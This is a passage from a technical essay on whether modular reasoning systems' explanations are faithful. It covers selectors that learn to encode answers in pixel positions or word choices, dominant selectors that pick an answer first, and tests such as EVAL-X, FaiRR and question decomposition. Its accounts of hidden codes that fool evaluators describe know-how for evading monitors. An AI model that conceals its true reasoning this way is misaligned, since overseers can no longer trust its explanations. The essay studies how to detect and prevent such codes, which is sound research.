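Stopping can also influence the answer, without a code. Creswell and Shanahan's science halter decides whether to stop in one call and picks the answer in another. Suppose that over eight rounds, a proof's conclusions resemble different choices. If training has already biased the network toward one choice, the first call could let the proof continue until a conclusion resembles that choice. The second call would then correctly match the conclusion to that choice.

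Medical researchers face the same problem if they check the results of a trial after every patient and stop as soon as the drug looks effective. Each result is genuine, but the stopping rule biases the trial's conclusion. Creswell and Shanahan trained their halter to stop only at the last conclusion of a reference proof, which should discourage biased stopping but doesn't rule it out.

The value function also acts as a selector, since its scores determine which candidate steps are kept. If some of twenty candidates lead toward "true" and others toward "false", choosing among them could decide the answer, even if the original selector was not biased toward either.

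### Genuine statements chosen for an answer

The stopping example works because the last call can read the conclusion in the ordinary way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, distinguish this kind of influence from hidden codes.

They use the term *Trojan explanation* for one that carries information in a way its readers wouldn't expect. The word-count and comma codes are examples, and so is a predictor that gives a default answer whenever the rationale contains no evidence for any other. A closed-world reasoner similarly answers "false" when it has received no proof, but its designers intended this.

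A *dominant selector* instead chooses an answer first and then passes on genuine statements that lead to it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short. The selector has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews. It has also learned to imitate human highlights, which tend not to include such words. So it classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes on "disappointed". The predictor also answers "negative", and the mistake looks like a simple overreaction to "disappointed". If the film had been about Hawaii, the model would have classified the review as positive.

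Jacovi and Goldberg describe the hidden process as "predict-select-predict". Some designers include the first prediction deliberately. In one model from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, the selector first predicts the answer from the full text and then uses that prediction to choose the rationale. According to the paper, this makes codes more likely, and the model relies on the check of leftover words to prevent them.

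Unlike the other route, a code works only if the receiver has learned it. A new predictor would read "disappointed" as negative but would have no reason to read "The film" that way. Training the modules in isolation can therefore prevent many codes without stopping a dominant selector. In line with this, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that explanations built only to convey a model's predictions scored well with an evaluator that had not been trained on them.

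Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give an example with three fair coins, A, B and C, in which the effect can be calculated. The answer copies A 90% of the time if C lands heads, and copies B 90% of the time if C lands tails. The selector may pass on only one coin's result.

Suppose the predictor has trained on random selections. It has learned that coins A and B each match the answer 70% of the time, the average of 90% when that coin matters and 50% when it doesn't. Its best policy is to repeat whichever coin it receives.

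A selector that always passes coin A to the predictor gives the system 70% accuracy. If the selector reads C first and passes whichever coin matters, accuracy rises to 90%, even though the predictor is the same and has never learned to interpret the selector's choice. The second selector doesn't settle on an answer before choosing, but its output omits the reason for the choice, much as in the troponin example.

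Jethani and colleagues proposed REAL-X, which trains predictors on random selections to prevent both hidden codes and the omission of branching items. But Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X still learned to leave out the branching item when it could select only one item.

The coins also illustrate the formal definition of encoding that Puli and colleagues propose. Let *v* be a set of items, *x*ᵥ their content, and *E*ᵥ an indicator that equals 1 when the selector chooses exactly that set. A selector encodes if, for some selections that actually occur, the answer *y* still depends on *E*ᵥ once the content is known. In that case:

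P(*y* | *x*ᵥ, *E*ᵥ = 1) ≠ P(*y* | *x*ᵥ)

Given coin A alone, the chance of a match is 70%. Learning that the selector chose A raises it to 90%, so the selector encodes. In the word-count code, knowing that a review begins with "The" barely helps to predict its verdict, but knowing that the selector passed along only "The" is enough to identify it.

This definition is broader than the meaning of "answer encoding" above. It covers position codes, omitted branching items, and a third type in which the selector predicts the answer and then passes on a word that suggests it. The third type closely resembles a dominant selector. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer calls the film "not great" and the day "terrible". The selector reads the comment about the film but passes on "terrible" because that word is a stronger sign of a bad review.

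Erin's puzzle can show how a dominant selector might work in a modular reasoner. Without sentence (1), "Erin is quiet", the rules no longer establish that Erin is kind, so the correct open-world answer to whether Erin is green is "unknown". But suppose the selector is biased toward "true", perhaps because similar questions in its training data usually had that answer. It passes on only sentence (4), "Kind people are green".

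The inference module has no fact about Erin to combine with the rule, so it might repeat the rule as its conclusion. The halter then receives "Kind people are green" and the question of whether Erin is green. A strict halter would return "unknown", because it has no evidence that Erin is kind. A lenient one might return "true" because both sentences are about being green.

This can happen without any module learning a code, and the selector passed on a genuine sentence. The trace doesn't justify the answer, but the answer still depends on it, since the same halter might well return "unknown" if given "Rough people are cold".

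Even a strict halter might not help if the inference module makes mistakes. The selector could pass on "Kind people are green. We know that Erin is young." An inference module that copies the end of the rule without checking its condition would write "Therefore, Erin is green". The halter would correctly return "true" given the input it received.

### What a valid proof still guarantees

Zheng and colleagues argue that accepting a rationale without understanding the selector is no better than accepting a black box's prediction. That seems right for film reviews. The word "disappointed" doesn't establish that the reviewer disliked the film, so the rationale is only as trustworthy as the process that chose it.

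The argument is weaker for deductive proofs, because a reader can check a proof without knowing how the system found it. If the supplied sentences are true and every step is valid, the conclusion is true no matter why the selector picked those sentences. With the original five sentences, even a selector as biased as possible toward "Erin is not green" would have no valid proof of it to pass on, though it could prevent the system from finding a proof that Erin is green.

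Similarly, a mathematician may believe a theorem before being able to prove it. That belief may guide the search for a proof, but others can check the finished proof without asking where the idea came from.

Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding fits this reply. When the selected statements logically determine the answer, learning that the selector chose them adds no information about it. A complete, valid proof therefore doesn't count as encoding, even if a dominant selector chose it. But the definition concerns what information the selection contains, not how the last module uses it. A halter that saw the whole proof could still ignore the argument and count its steps.

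So a proof can justify the answer even if the selector is biased, but it doesn't explain the selection. If a question has 3,000 valid proofs, the one the system prints doesn't show why the selector picked it, or whether the selector picked the answer first.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest presenting the selected words only as evidence for a decision already made. In their alternative, predict-select-verify, the predictor first answers from the full text. A selector then picks words, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. For a deductive problem, a logic program could do the checking instead, which would be stricter because the predictor may repeat its own mistake.

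The guarantee depends on someone checking the steps. Creswell and Shanahan's system uses trained networks to draw conclusions and to score them, and both kinds of network sometimes accept invalid steps. Selecting among many candidates can make these rare mistakes more common. Suppose each of 20 candidate steps has an independent 1% chance of containing an error that favors the selector's preferred answer. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. At a 5% error rate, it is about 64%. A value function that shares the selector's preference could then pick the faulty step.

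Valid steps alone also can't justify an answer that rests on failing to find a proof. If the selector never passes on "Erin is quiet", the system may run out of rounds and return "unknown", or "false" under the closed-world assumption, even if every step it took was valid. Failing to find a proof is evidence about Erin only if the search was thorough.

For small puzzles, a program can check that directly. With sentence (1) removed, the only fact is that Erin is young. The three rules require someone to be quiet, kind or rough, so none of them applies and nothing more can be derived. But this check needs the whole list of sentences, so it can't be done from a trace that contains only the selected ones.

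Rules with exceptions cause a different problem. Suppose we restore sentence (1), change sentence (4) to "Kind people are usually green", and add the rule "Young people are never green". The selector could pass along the sentences showing that Erin is kind, then the rule that kind people are usually green. It would be reasonable to conclude from those sentences that Erin is green, but the full list also includes the fact that she is young, so she is not green.

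In ordinary deduction, adding premises never makes a valid argument invalid, but when rules have exceptions, one more sentence can overturn the conclusion. Restricted information flow makes such errors harder to catch, because the inference module can't account for an exception it never receives. Someone checking the step with only the selected sentences would miss it too. EntailmentBank allows conclusions that a person would typically draw, so its proofs could have this weakness even when each step seems sensible.

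Conflicting premises give the selector even more control. Suppose one witness reports that Erin is quiet and another that Erin is rough, and the list also includes the rule "Rough people are not green". The first report leads to a valid proof that Erin is green, and the second to a valid proof that Erin is not. The premises can't all be true, so the guarantee no longer applies, but a reader couldn't tell this from either proof alone. A user could also ask the system to look for a proof of the opposite answer, but a selector with a strong enough preference might not find it.

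## Experiments in which selectors learned to encode the answer

The clearest evidence that selectors learn to encode the answer comes from image and text classifiers. These models have the same two parts as the film-review examples, but none of them produces a proof. Applying the results to modular reasoners is therefore an inference, and its strength depends on how similarly the two kinds of model are trained.

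### One pixel per digit

Jethani and colleagues tested their lemmas on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, where the model has to name the digit in a 28 × 28 image (784 pixels). One method they tried, L2X, trains the selector and predictor together and passes a fixed number of pixels to the predictor. They tried numbers between 1 and 200 and kept the smallest that brought accuracy within 5% of a model that received the whole image.

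When L2X selected a single pixel, the predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the model that saw the whole image. The brightness of one pixel isn't enough to identify a digit, but the choice of one pixel out of 784 can convey up to 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only about 3.3. The selector had evidently classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's location, as the first lemma predicts. It learned this code without anyone designing it, and the accuracy figure gave no sign of it.

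### An evaluator that has not learned the code

To detect a code, researchers need a second predictor that can make predictions from the selected pixels but hasn't learned the code. One candidate is a model trained on whole images, but its answers could be wrong just because it was never trained on images with most of their pixels missing.

A common fix, called ROAR, is to train a new model on the selected pixels. But the new model, like the original predictor, could learn which locations go with which digits. It could then also score about 96%, which would make the selections look like excellent explanations.

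Jethani and colleagues' evaluator, EVAL-X, trains on random selections instead. Each pixel in a training image independently has an even chance of being blanked, so EVAL-X can learn only from the brightness of the remaining pixels. After training, it tries to name the digit from the pixels that a selector chose.

The table compares four methods. INVASE is another published method that trains both modules together. REAL-X trains its predictor on random selections and rewards its selector when that predictor gets the right answer. BASE-X is a control that uses REAL-X's optimization procedure but trains the modules together.

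| Method | Predictor trains on | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| L2X | The selector's choices | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | The selector's choices | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | The selector's choices | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | Random selections | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4% is about what a program would score by always answering "1", the most common digit in the test set. Comparing BASE-X with REAL-X is also informative because the two methods differ mainly in what the predictor trains on.

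A drop in the last column can occur without a code, though, because EVAL-X may do badly on selections unlike its training images. Coin flips left about 392 pixels in each of those images, so a selection of only a few pixels is unlike any of them. This hardly matters for L2X, since one pixel couldn't identify the digit anyway. BASE-X's selections themselves suggest a code, since BASE-X often marked a 1 or a 7 by choosing few pixels or none.

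INVASE's result is harder to interpret. Jethani and colleagues report that it chose much the same pixels for every digit, so its selections could encode little about the answer. Its drop to 50.3% may come more from EVAL-X's difficulty with sparse images than from encoding. Even REAL-X lost seven percentage points, although its predictor never trained on the selector's choices.

Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X's reliability on a smaller problem with 11 input numbers. Eleven inputs allow only 2,048 selections, so they could train a separate model for each one. EVAL-X's scores were too low by at most 0.027, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This check is impossible for images, which allow 2⁷⁸⁴ selections.

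A high score with EVAL-X doesn't rule out a dominant selector either, since a selector could recognize the digit first and then pass on pixels that suggest it.

### Leaving out the deciding fact

The 11-number problem also tests the second lemma, about items that matter only because they determine which other items matter. Each case has 11 random numbers and a yes-or-no answer. If the eleventh number is negative, one formula determines the chance of "yes" from some of the other numbers. Otherwise, another formula uses different ones. The eleventh number is therefore relevant in every case.

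REAL-X selected the eleventh number every time in all three versions of the problem. The three jointly trained methods selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases, but leaving it out didn't reduce their accuracy. In one version, INVASE selected it 41.1% of the time and got 71.3% of the answers right, compared with 70.1% for REAL-X, so a comparison by accuracy would have favored the method with incomplete explanations.

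In *Hide&Seek* (2026), Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps explain how an omitted input can become a signal. Their example is a café whose profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate sales on cold days, and on coffee and iced drink sales on warm days. Temperature determines which sales matter, so an explanation should always include it. But the selector can leave it out on warm days, and the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means "warm".

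Ellinson and colleagues prove that a selector can use this trick whenever an item matters only through its category, such as warm or cold. The selector can omit the item when it falls into the most common category without losing accuracy. In the 11-number problem, the eleventh number is negative half the time, so this strategy would select it in 50% of cases. When they reran the experiment, INVASE selected it in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%.

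The match with the predicted 50% is suggestive, but the proof shows only that a selector can omit the item this often, and other codes can omit it more. In a later run with slightly correlated inputs, INVASE selected the eleventh number only 5.9% of the time. Ellinson and colleagues also calculated that adding the missing eleventh number back into INVASE's selections would raise the share of relevant items selected from 83–90% to at least 99.8%. Almost everything INVASE missed was therefore the item that decided between the formulas.

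### What people could tell from the selections

Jethani and colleagues repeated their comparison on 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X classified 75.0% correctly with its own predictor but 54.0% with EVAL-X, barely better than guessing. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections for 50 of the X-rays by whether the selected regions showed enough to make the diagnosis. On average, REAL-X ranked 1.08, where 1 is the best possible, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

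The radiologists judged whether the selected regions would justify a diagnosis, but they could not tell whether a model had used those regions as a radiologist would. Their ranking shows that experts can notice poor selections even when the model's accuracy looks fine, but a selector that encoded the answer in sensible-looking regions might also have ranked well.

Zheng and colleagues asked whether people can predict what a selector will choose. They used two rationale models that each select roughly a quarter of the words and sort sentences from film reviews into five grades, from strongly negative to strongly positive. They replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a close synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". People checked 100 of these replacements and judged that 91 kept the same sentiment. They thought the original rationale would still support the answer in all 91.

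The main analysis included only replacements that left the model's answer unchanged. Even so, the rationale changed in 33.5% of cases for the more accurate model and 22.6% for the other. In the more accurate model, over 70% of these changes affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away from it.

Zheng and colleagues then showed graduate students with machine-learning experience ten examples of a model's selections before and after a replacement. For each of 20 new examples, the students had to pick the model's real selections over a mismatched alternative. Together they got 45 of 80 answers right, where guessing would average 40, and some described their method as "lots of guessing". The students clearly hadn't learned to predict the selector well, though a study this small could miss a modest ability to do so.

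Neither result demonstrates a code. The answer stayed the same in every case counted, so the changes in the rationale weren't signaling a different answer. A selector might switch between equally good words, much as a prover might switch between a question's many valid proofs. But the study does undermine the idea that users understand a rationale model because they can read its rationales. If they can't predict how the selector will react to a synonym, they would probably also struggle to notice a code.

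### Remedies and their gaps

*Checking the unselected words.* *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a module that tries to predict the answer from the unselected words, and tests it on reviews of how beers look. In one of the models tested, the selector predicts the answer before choosing a rationale. Without the extra module, this model's predictor got 87.0% of the answers right from about eight words per review, almost the same as the 87.1% for a model that received every word. But a separate classifier trained on the unselected words got 85.8%.

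A predictor scored 74.3% on randomly selected words and 83.1% on the leftovers. The trained selector had therefore left behind more useful words than random selection did, yet its own predictor did far better than the one given randomly selected words. It's hard to explain both results unless the selector was encoding the answer in its choice of words.

Adding the extra module lowered accuracy on the leftover words to 73.6% and lowered the model's own accuracy by less than two points. A classifier with no words at all would score about 51%, so the leftovers still contained a lot of information. People guessing the sentiment from the leftovers were right 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% for leftovers from an older model without the module. The module makes rationales more complete, but they could still contain a cue to the answer.

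The same paper describes a more likely example of a code hidden in sensible words. When the researchers allowed the older model only very short rationales, it tended to select colors, such as "yellow" or "dark-brown". They suspect the selector was using some colors to mean "positive" and others to mean "negative". The model got only 76.4% right, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full reviews, so any such code worked poorly on new reviews. But color is also part of how a beer looks, and the selector may just have given it too much weight.

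*Competing selectors.* Chang and colleagues prove that their method favors informative words, but the proof assumes that, within each class, words occur independently and the selector chooses each one independently. Real sentences don't work like this. For example, "not" changes the meaning of "good". In experiments, the method's selections matched human highlights better than an older model's in most tests. For the appearance of beers, 76.2% of the words it selected were also highlighted by people, compared with 72.0% for the older model. For smell, though, it scored 50.3%, compared with the older model's 70.5%.

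The method also makes it easy to find words in the input that support either answer. The selector takes a class as input and looks for evidence of it, whether or not that class is correct. From a review that praised a beer's appearance, it selected "two inches of frothy light brown head" as positive evidence and "really light body like water" as negative evidence. The second phrase describes how the beer feels in the mouth rather than its appearance, but a reader who received only that phrase could easily conclude that the review was negative.

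*Separate training.* The phrase "faithful by construction" also appears in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a method called FRESH. It has three stages:

1. A first classifier learns to predict the answer from the full text. Its attention weights or gradients then provide a score for how important each word is.
2. An extractor passes on the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous passage.
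3. A second classifier learns to predict the answer from the extracted text alone.

The second classifier sends no feedback to the extractor, so nothing rewards the extractor for developing a code. In the versions that extract a fixed share of each text, the length of the extract can't easily signal the answer either. Jain and colleagues report that FRESH was more accurate than jointly trained models and easier to train.

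But their guarantee covers only the last stage. They argue that the extract is a faithful explanation because "this was the only text available to the predictor", and they allow the importance scores to be unfaithful. Those scores come from a model that has already learned to predict the answer from the full text. FRESH removes the incentive to encode the answer in the extract, but the second classifier could still learn to predict the answer from any incidental difference between the extracts for positive and negative texts.

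*Random replacements.* Ellinson and colleagues' model, Hide&Seek, keeps joint training but replaces each unselected value with a random draw from the values that item usually takes, instead of a blank. In the café example, the predictor would always receive a plausible temperature and couldn't tell whether it was real. To make training easier, the model actually mixes each real value with a random one in varying proportions, instead of choosing one or the other.

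Hide&Seek selected the deciding number in a median of 100% of cases, the same as REAL-X, and took about 5 seconds to REAL-X's 76. The result held when the inputs were strongly correlated. On harder problems built from real credit-card data, it found 87% to 96% of the relevant items when one item determined which others mattered, but 28% to 39% of the items it selected were irrelevant.

Ellinson and colleagues claim that codes are impossible in an ideal version that either keeps or replaces each item and draws replacements that fit the items it keeps. They treat the selection as fixed, but in practice the selector chooses it after examining the input. Suppose the input includes an irrelevant coin flip, and the selector and predictor use heads to mean "true" and tails to mean "false". If the coin happens to match the answer, the selector keeps it. If not, the selector leaves it out and the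 model flips a new coin. The coin the predictor receives matches the answer 75% of the time, even though every replacement follows the ideal rule.

Their experiments showed no sign of such a code, and the penalty for selecting items would discourage it. Random replacement would be an odd fix for a prover anyway, because it would mix real premises with invented ones.

### Conditions that a modular prover shares

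The strongest cases of encoding had several features in common. The selector could work out the answer from the full input, training rewarded it for the predictor's accuracy, and the predictor trained on that selector's choices. A tight limit on the number of items, or a penalty for each one, made a code more attractive than a full explanation. Creswell and Shanahan's system shares some of these conditions:

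| Condition | Jointly trained classifiers | Creswell and Shanahan's system |
|---|---|---|
| The selector can work out the answer | Yes | Probably, since it receives the question and every sentence |
| Training rewards the selector for correct final answers | Yes | No, it imitates reference proofs |
| Later modules train on this selector's choices | Yes | No, they train on reference proofs |
| Training favors very small selections | Yes | Only indirectly, through short reference proofs |

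Separate training makes a code like L2X's unlikely in their system, though it does less to prevent a dominant selector.

A designer could easily lose this protection by continuing to train the whole system with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for each extra step. The middle two conditions would then hold, and the fourth would be stronger. Language models can already read sentences for their meaning, which L2X's predictor could not do when its training began. That probably makes codes slower to develop, but it doesn't remove the reward for them.

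Testing a prover with its own version of EVAL-X would also be harder than testing an image classifier, because a handwritten digit is usually still recognizable from half its pixels, while half the premises of a proof rarely prove anything. If each sentence has a 50% chance of being kept, all three sentences needed to show that Erin is green remain only one time in eight, and all six sentences of a longer proof remain one time in 64. An evaluator trained this way would see mostly incomplete proofs and might learn to guess from fragments. Training it on complete proofs from another source would avoid this, but it could then learn any pattern in those proofs that happened to correlate with the answer.

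## Tests that change the premises or the proof

Training a separate evaluator for proofs is difficult, but testers can change the premises or the proof and see whether the answer changes as it should. Creswell and Shanahan ran two such tests on their own system, both times by removing sentences it needed.

### Answering without the right premises

They compared the modular system with two single models of the same size. One, called Proof + Answer, writes a whole proof and then an answer. The other is their adaptation of EntailmentWriter.

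For the science questions, they swapped the supplied sentences for those of another problem, chosen at random. For ProofWriter, they kept only the rules needed for the proof and removed the facts. Erin's puzzle would shrink to "Quiet people are kind" and "Kind people are green", with nothing about Erin. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each system still gave the original answer:

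| System | Science, right sentences | Science, random sentences | ProofWriter, complete | ProofWriter, rules only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Modular system | 72.4% | 9.4% | 78.3% | 29.5% |
| Proof + Answer | 64.6% | 30.0% | 65.4% | 61.2% |
| EntailmentWriter | 50.0% | 23.0% | 53.5% | 53.4% |

(The modular system ran without its value function here. With it, accuracy rises to 83.2% on the science questions and 88.1% on ProofWriter.)

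Creswell and Shanahan argue that a system that reasons from its premises should fail without them. In their test, the modular system's accuracy fell by 63.0 points on the science questions and 48.8 on ProofWriter, much more than either single model's did. They conclude that only the modular system reliably uses its trace on ProofWriter.

But the comparison is uneven, because the modular system can return "unknown" and the single models must always answer. The science questions printed in the paper have four choices, so guessing would get about 25% right. Both single models scored close to that when given random sentences. On ProofWriter, where every problem in the test has a true-or-false answer, guessing would get 50% right.

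A system could also score 9.4% on the science questions by guessing on 38% of them and returning "unknown" on the rest. Creswell and Shanahan don't give the abstention rate for this test, so the low score may mainly mean that the halter detects conclusions unrelated to the question, which is useful but isn't the same as relying on the proof.

EntailmentWriter's tiny drop on ProofWriter is even less informative, because the model scored only 53.5% with all the facts and so had almost no accuracy to lose.

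A large drop in accuracy wouldn't show that a single model's answer depends on its proof either. Random sentences would also ruin the accuracy of a model that ignored its proof and worked out the answer directly from the supplied sentences. In the modular system, the sentences can affect the answer only through the trace, but the design guarantees this without an experiment.

### Right answers with no facts

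More surprisingly, the modular system was usually right when it answered in the rules-only test. With the facts removed, it returned "unknown" on 69.7% of problems and answered the other 30.3%. Since 29.5% of all problems counted as right, about 97% of its answers were right (29.5 / 30.3), whereas guessing would have got about half right. The 97% is calculated from the published percentages; Creswell and Shanahan do not report it.

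"Right" here means that the answer matched the original puzzle's. For the altered puzzles, the correct response was "unknown", because no valid proof existed. The system was behaving like someone who is told that quiet people are kind and kind people are green, but is told nothing about Erin, and still gives the original answer that Erin is green.

Nearly all the answers the system gives on complete puzzles are also right. Removing the facts therefore made it answer less often, but the answers it did give were almost as accurate.

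One likely cause is the test's setup, which kept only the rules the proof needed. The last rule in a proof always ends with the property in question, with or without a "not". If the rules include "Kind people are green", then "Erin is green" must have been true in the original puzzle and "Erin is not green" must have been false, so the selection of rules reveals the answer. Creswell and Shanahan recognize that this can happen, and suggest that Proof + Answer looks for a rule whose ending matches the question. They describe this as a problem for the single models, but the modular system could benefit from it too.

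The leak would still have to get through the later modules. An inference module that copies the ends of rules could pass it on, especially when a rule names an individual. One rule in the training examples ends with "then the lion is nice", which is exactly the statement the system has to judge. If the rule is general, such as "Kind people are green", the halter would also have to be lenient enough to accept the rule as evidence about Erin.

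Some puzzles may also have remained solvable because the filtering missed a fact. The published results don't separate these causes, but a logic program could check for this one. Keeping every rule, instead of only the necessary ones, would remove much of the leak. It would also help to know whether the system mostly answered when a rule named the individual in the question.

If copying is the explanation, the answers may still have been causally faithful, because changing "the lion is nice" to "the lion is not nice" would probably have changed the halter's answer. But the proofs didn't justify the answers, and a reader could have seen this from the absence of any facts.

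### Invented facts

Creswell and Shanahan also counted how often each system used statements that weren't in the supplied list. On science problems with distractors, Proof + Answer made up facts in 60% of cases, while the modular system never did.

They also combined the modular system's halter with a single model that writes the whole proof. This combination made up facts in 23% of the problems with distractors. Adding the value function raised that rate to 40%. It also raised accuracy from 60.3% to 76.2%, slightly above the full modular system's 72.9%, so choosing by accuracy would have favored the system that made up facts more often.

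Hiding the question doesn't seem to be why the modular system made up no facts, though. EntailmentWriter receives everything, including the question, and it also made up no facts on these problems and did so in only 3% of the problems without distractors. Both systems refer to supplied sentences by label, which may explain the result. On ProofWriter, no system made up facts in more than 4% of problems at any depth, so even the models that write out their premises freely had mostly learned not to invent them.

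### FaiRR and changes of wording

In *FaiRR* (2022), Sanyal, Singh and Ren describe a prover that needs no learned halter to give the answer. It divides selection between two modules and leaves the final comparison to ordinary code:

| Module | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Rule selector | The statement to judge, all facts and all rules | One rule, or a signal to stop |
| Fact selector | The statement, the selected rule and all facts | One or more facts |
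| Composer | The selected rule and facts | One conclusion |
| Solver (ordinary code) | The statement and all conclusions | True, False or Unknown |

For Erin, the rule selector would pick "Quiet people are kind", the fact selector would add "Erin is quiet", and the composer would write "Erin is kind". A second round would produce "Erin is green". The rule selector would then stop the process, and the solver would find the statement among the conclusions.

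Sanyal and colleagues trained the three learned modules separately. The solver only looks for matching text, so it can't learn a code based on the order or number of steps. But the module that decides when to stop sees the whole problem, including the statement, so it can still turn a provable answer into "unknown". Of the 50 errors Sanyal and colleagues examined, 80% came from stopping too early.

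Their main experiments replaced words in the puzzles with words that the models had not met in training. They compared FaiRR with the version of ProofWriter that derives one fact at a time, after training both on puzzles of up to three steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Puzzles | ProofWriter | FaiRR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original wording | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| New names | 89.6% | 96.8% |
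| New properties | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| New names and properties | 94.8% | 95.4% |

FaiRR's advantage over ProofWriter on problems with new names grew as proofs got longer. On three-step problems, FaiRR got 89.8% right and ProofWriter got 72.7%. Sanyal and colleagues take this as a sign that FaiRR relies less on accidental patterns involving names. They may be right, but if unfamiliar words are the problem, it is odd that ProofWriter did better when both names and properties were new than when only the names were.

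These tests also check only that the answer stays the same when the change is irrelevant. They don't check that it changes when the proof does, which causal faithfulness also requires. A program that always answered "true" would be perfectly consistent across all the rewordings.

A smaller case study gives more detail about individual steps. Sanyal and colleagues took puzzles that ProofWriter had got wrong, cut them down to the essential sentences, and put the others back one at a time. From "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and "Chris is blue", ProofWriter correctly concluded that Chris is quiet. When the researchers added "Steve is blue", it concluded that *Dave* is quiet, and still cited the first two sentences as its proof.

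So the cited sentences alone hadn't determined the conclusion. FaiRR's composer can't make this particular mistake, because it never receives the sentence about Steve. But the examples all come from puzzles that ProofWriter failed, so they don't show how often an unselected sentence affects that model's conclusions.

### Subquestions in separate contexts

Another way to restrict information is to divide the question. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested factored decomposition. Asked whether The Shins formed before Paramore, a model first writes a subquestion for each band, asking when it formed. It answers each subquestion in a separate call, without seeing the original question. In a final call, the model receives the original question, the subquestions and their answers (1996 and 2004), and answers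 "yes".

The comparison included ordinary chain of thought and an intermediate method that writes the same kind of subquestions and answers in one continuous text. With the intermediate method, readers can distinguish the effect of the format from that of separating the contexts. All three methods used the same model, from the time of Claude 1.3, on 1,200 questions from four sets.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues changed the reasoning in two ways. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each step and asked for an answer based on what was left. A higher score means the model needed more of its reasoning to reach its usual answer. In the corruption test, they had a model insert a mistake into one step, regenerated the later steps, and checked whether the final answer changed.

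They also tested for bias by adding a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong answer. If accuracy drops and the reasoning never mentions the suggestion, something outside the stated reasoning influenced the result.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
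| Answers changed by a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change after a wrong suggestion (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |

Separate contexts gave the best result on all three tests of faithfulness. In the corruption test, most of the gain came from writing subquestions, which raised the share of changed answers by 19.1 percentage points within a single context. Separating the contexts added another 4.9 points. In the truncation and wrong-suggestion tests, nearly all the benefit came from the separation, and writing subquestions in one context made the model more vulnerable to suggestions.

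The method gained this benefit but was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. It was still 2.1 points more accurate than having the model answer directly after seeing some examples. Part of the loss may come from subquestions that don't make sense by themselves, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues sometimes found in the outputs.

The 33.6% figure may understate how often the model relied on its reasoning, because some mistakes shouldn't change the answer. For example, if a mistake changes the year The Shins formed from 1996 to 1997, the answer should still be "yes". A better corruption test would include only mistakes that ought to change the answer.

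The final call also receives the original question, so the model can still answer directly from the question. A wrong suggestion could influence that call or which subquestions the model asks. Another test, in which the correct answer to every example in the prompt was "A", showed no clear difference between the three methods.

### Recent systems that keep the problem in view

Two studies from 2026 suggest that this direct path matters. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) edited intermediate results while leaving the original problem visible. In one task, a model reads a short program, writes out the value of each variable at each step, and predicts the program's output. The experimenters then changed one of those values and asked for the output again. A model that relied on its written steps should have given a different output.

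The largest of the 12 models, with 235 billion parameters, gave an output consistent with its own steps 74% of the time, but it was consistent both before and after the edit in only 16% of cases. It could have computed the output directly from the program, which would explain why the edit made so little difference. Some failures may also reflect difficulty carrying out the remaining steps. Across the 12 models, the average gap between the two measures was 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks.

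Telling the model to rely on the intermediate results did not reliably help. When told to treat them as the ultimate truth, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 52% to 63% on grading chemistry answers but fell from 31% to 21% on checking facts. This is a reason for caution about the prompt in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which gives the last step both the question and the subanswers and tells it to "defer to them entirely". That instruction discourages the model from solving the question again, but the model still has the information it needs to do so.

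In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied a reasoner that sends its answer and an explanation to a verifier. The verifier, which also receives the evidence, returns a final answer and a judgment of whether the evidence supports it. On 400 questions, Zhang and Wu kept the evidence and the proposed answer fixed and changed only the explanation.

Harmless rewording of the explanation changed the verdict on support in 1% to 4% of cases, depending on the dataset, while factual errors changed it in 34% to 55%. The final answer changed less often, in 2% to 30% of the cases with errors. So the explanation had a causal effect, but mainly on whether the verifier approved the answer. The verifier also saw the evidence, so it often didn't need the explanation to find the answer.

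Some newer systems separate contexts more strictly. In *Hermes* (2026), a main model delegates tasks to subagents, which are separate model calls that never receive the original problem. The main model receives their reports but not the work behind them. Because it also has the original problem, it could reach an answer without relying on those reports.

*PARSER* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for reading long documents and describes a case where it failed. The system was asked who the husband of Princess Elene of Georgia was. A subagent gave a misleading report, which the lead model couldn't check because it had no access to the source. This suggests that the lead model relied on the report, as causal faithfulness requires. It also shows that a restriction that forces this reliance can keep a module from detecting errors in the report.

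### A protocol for Erin's puzzle

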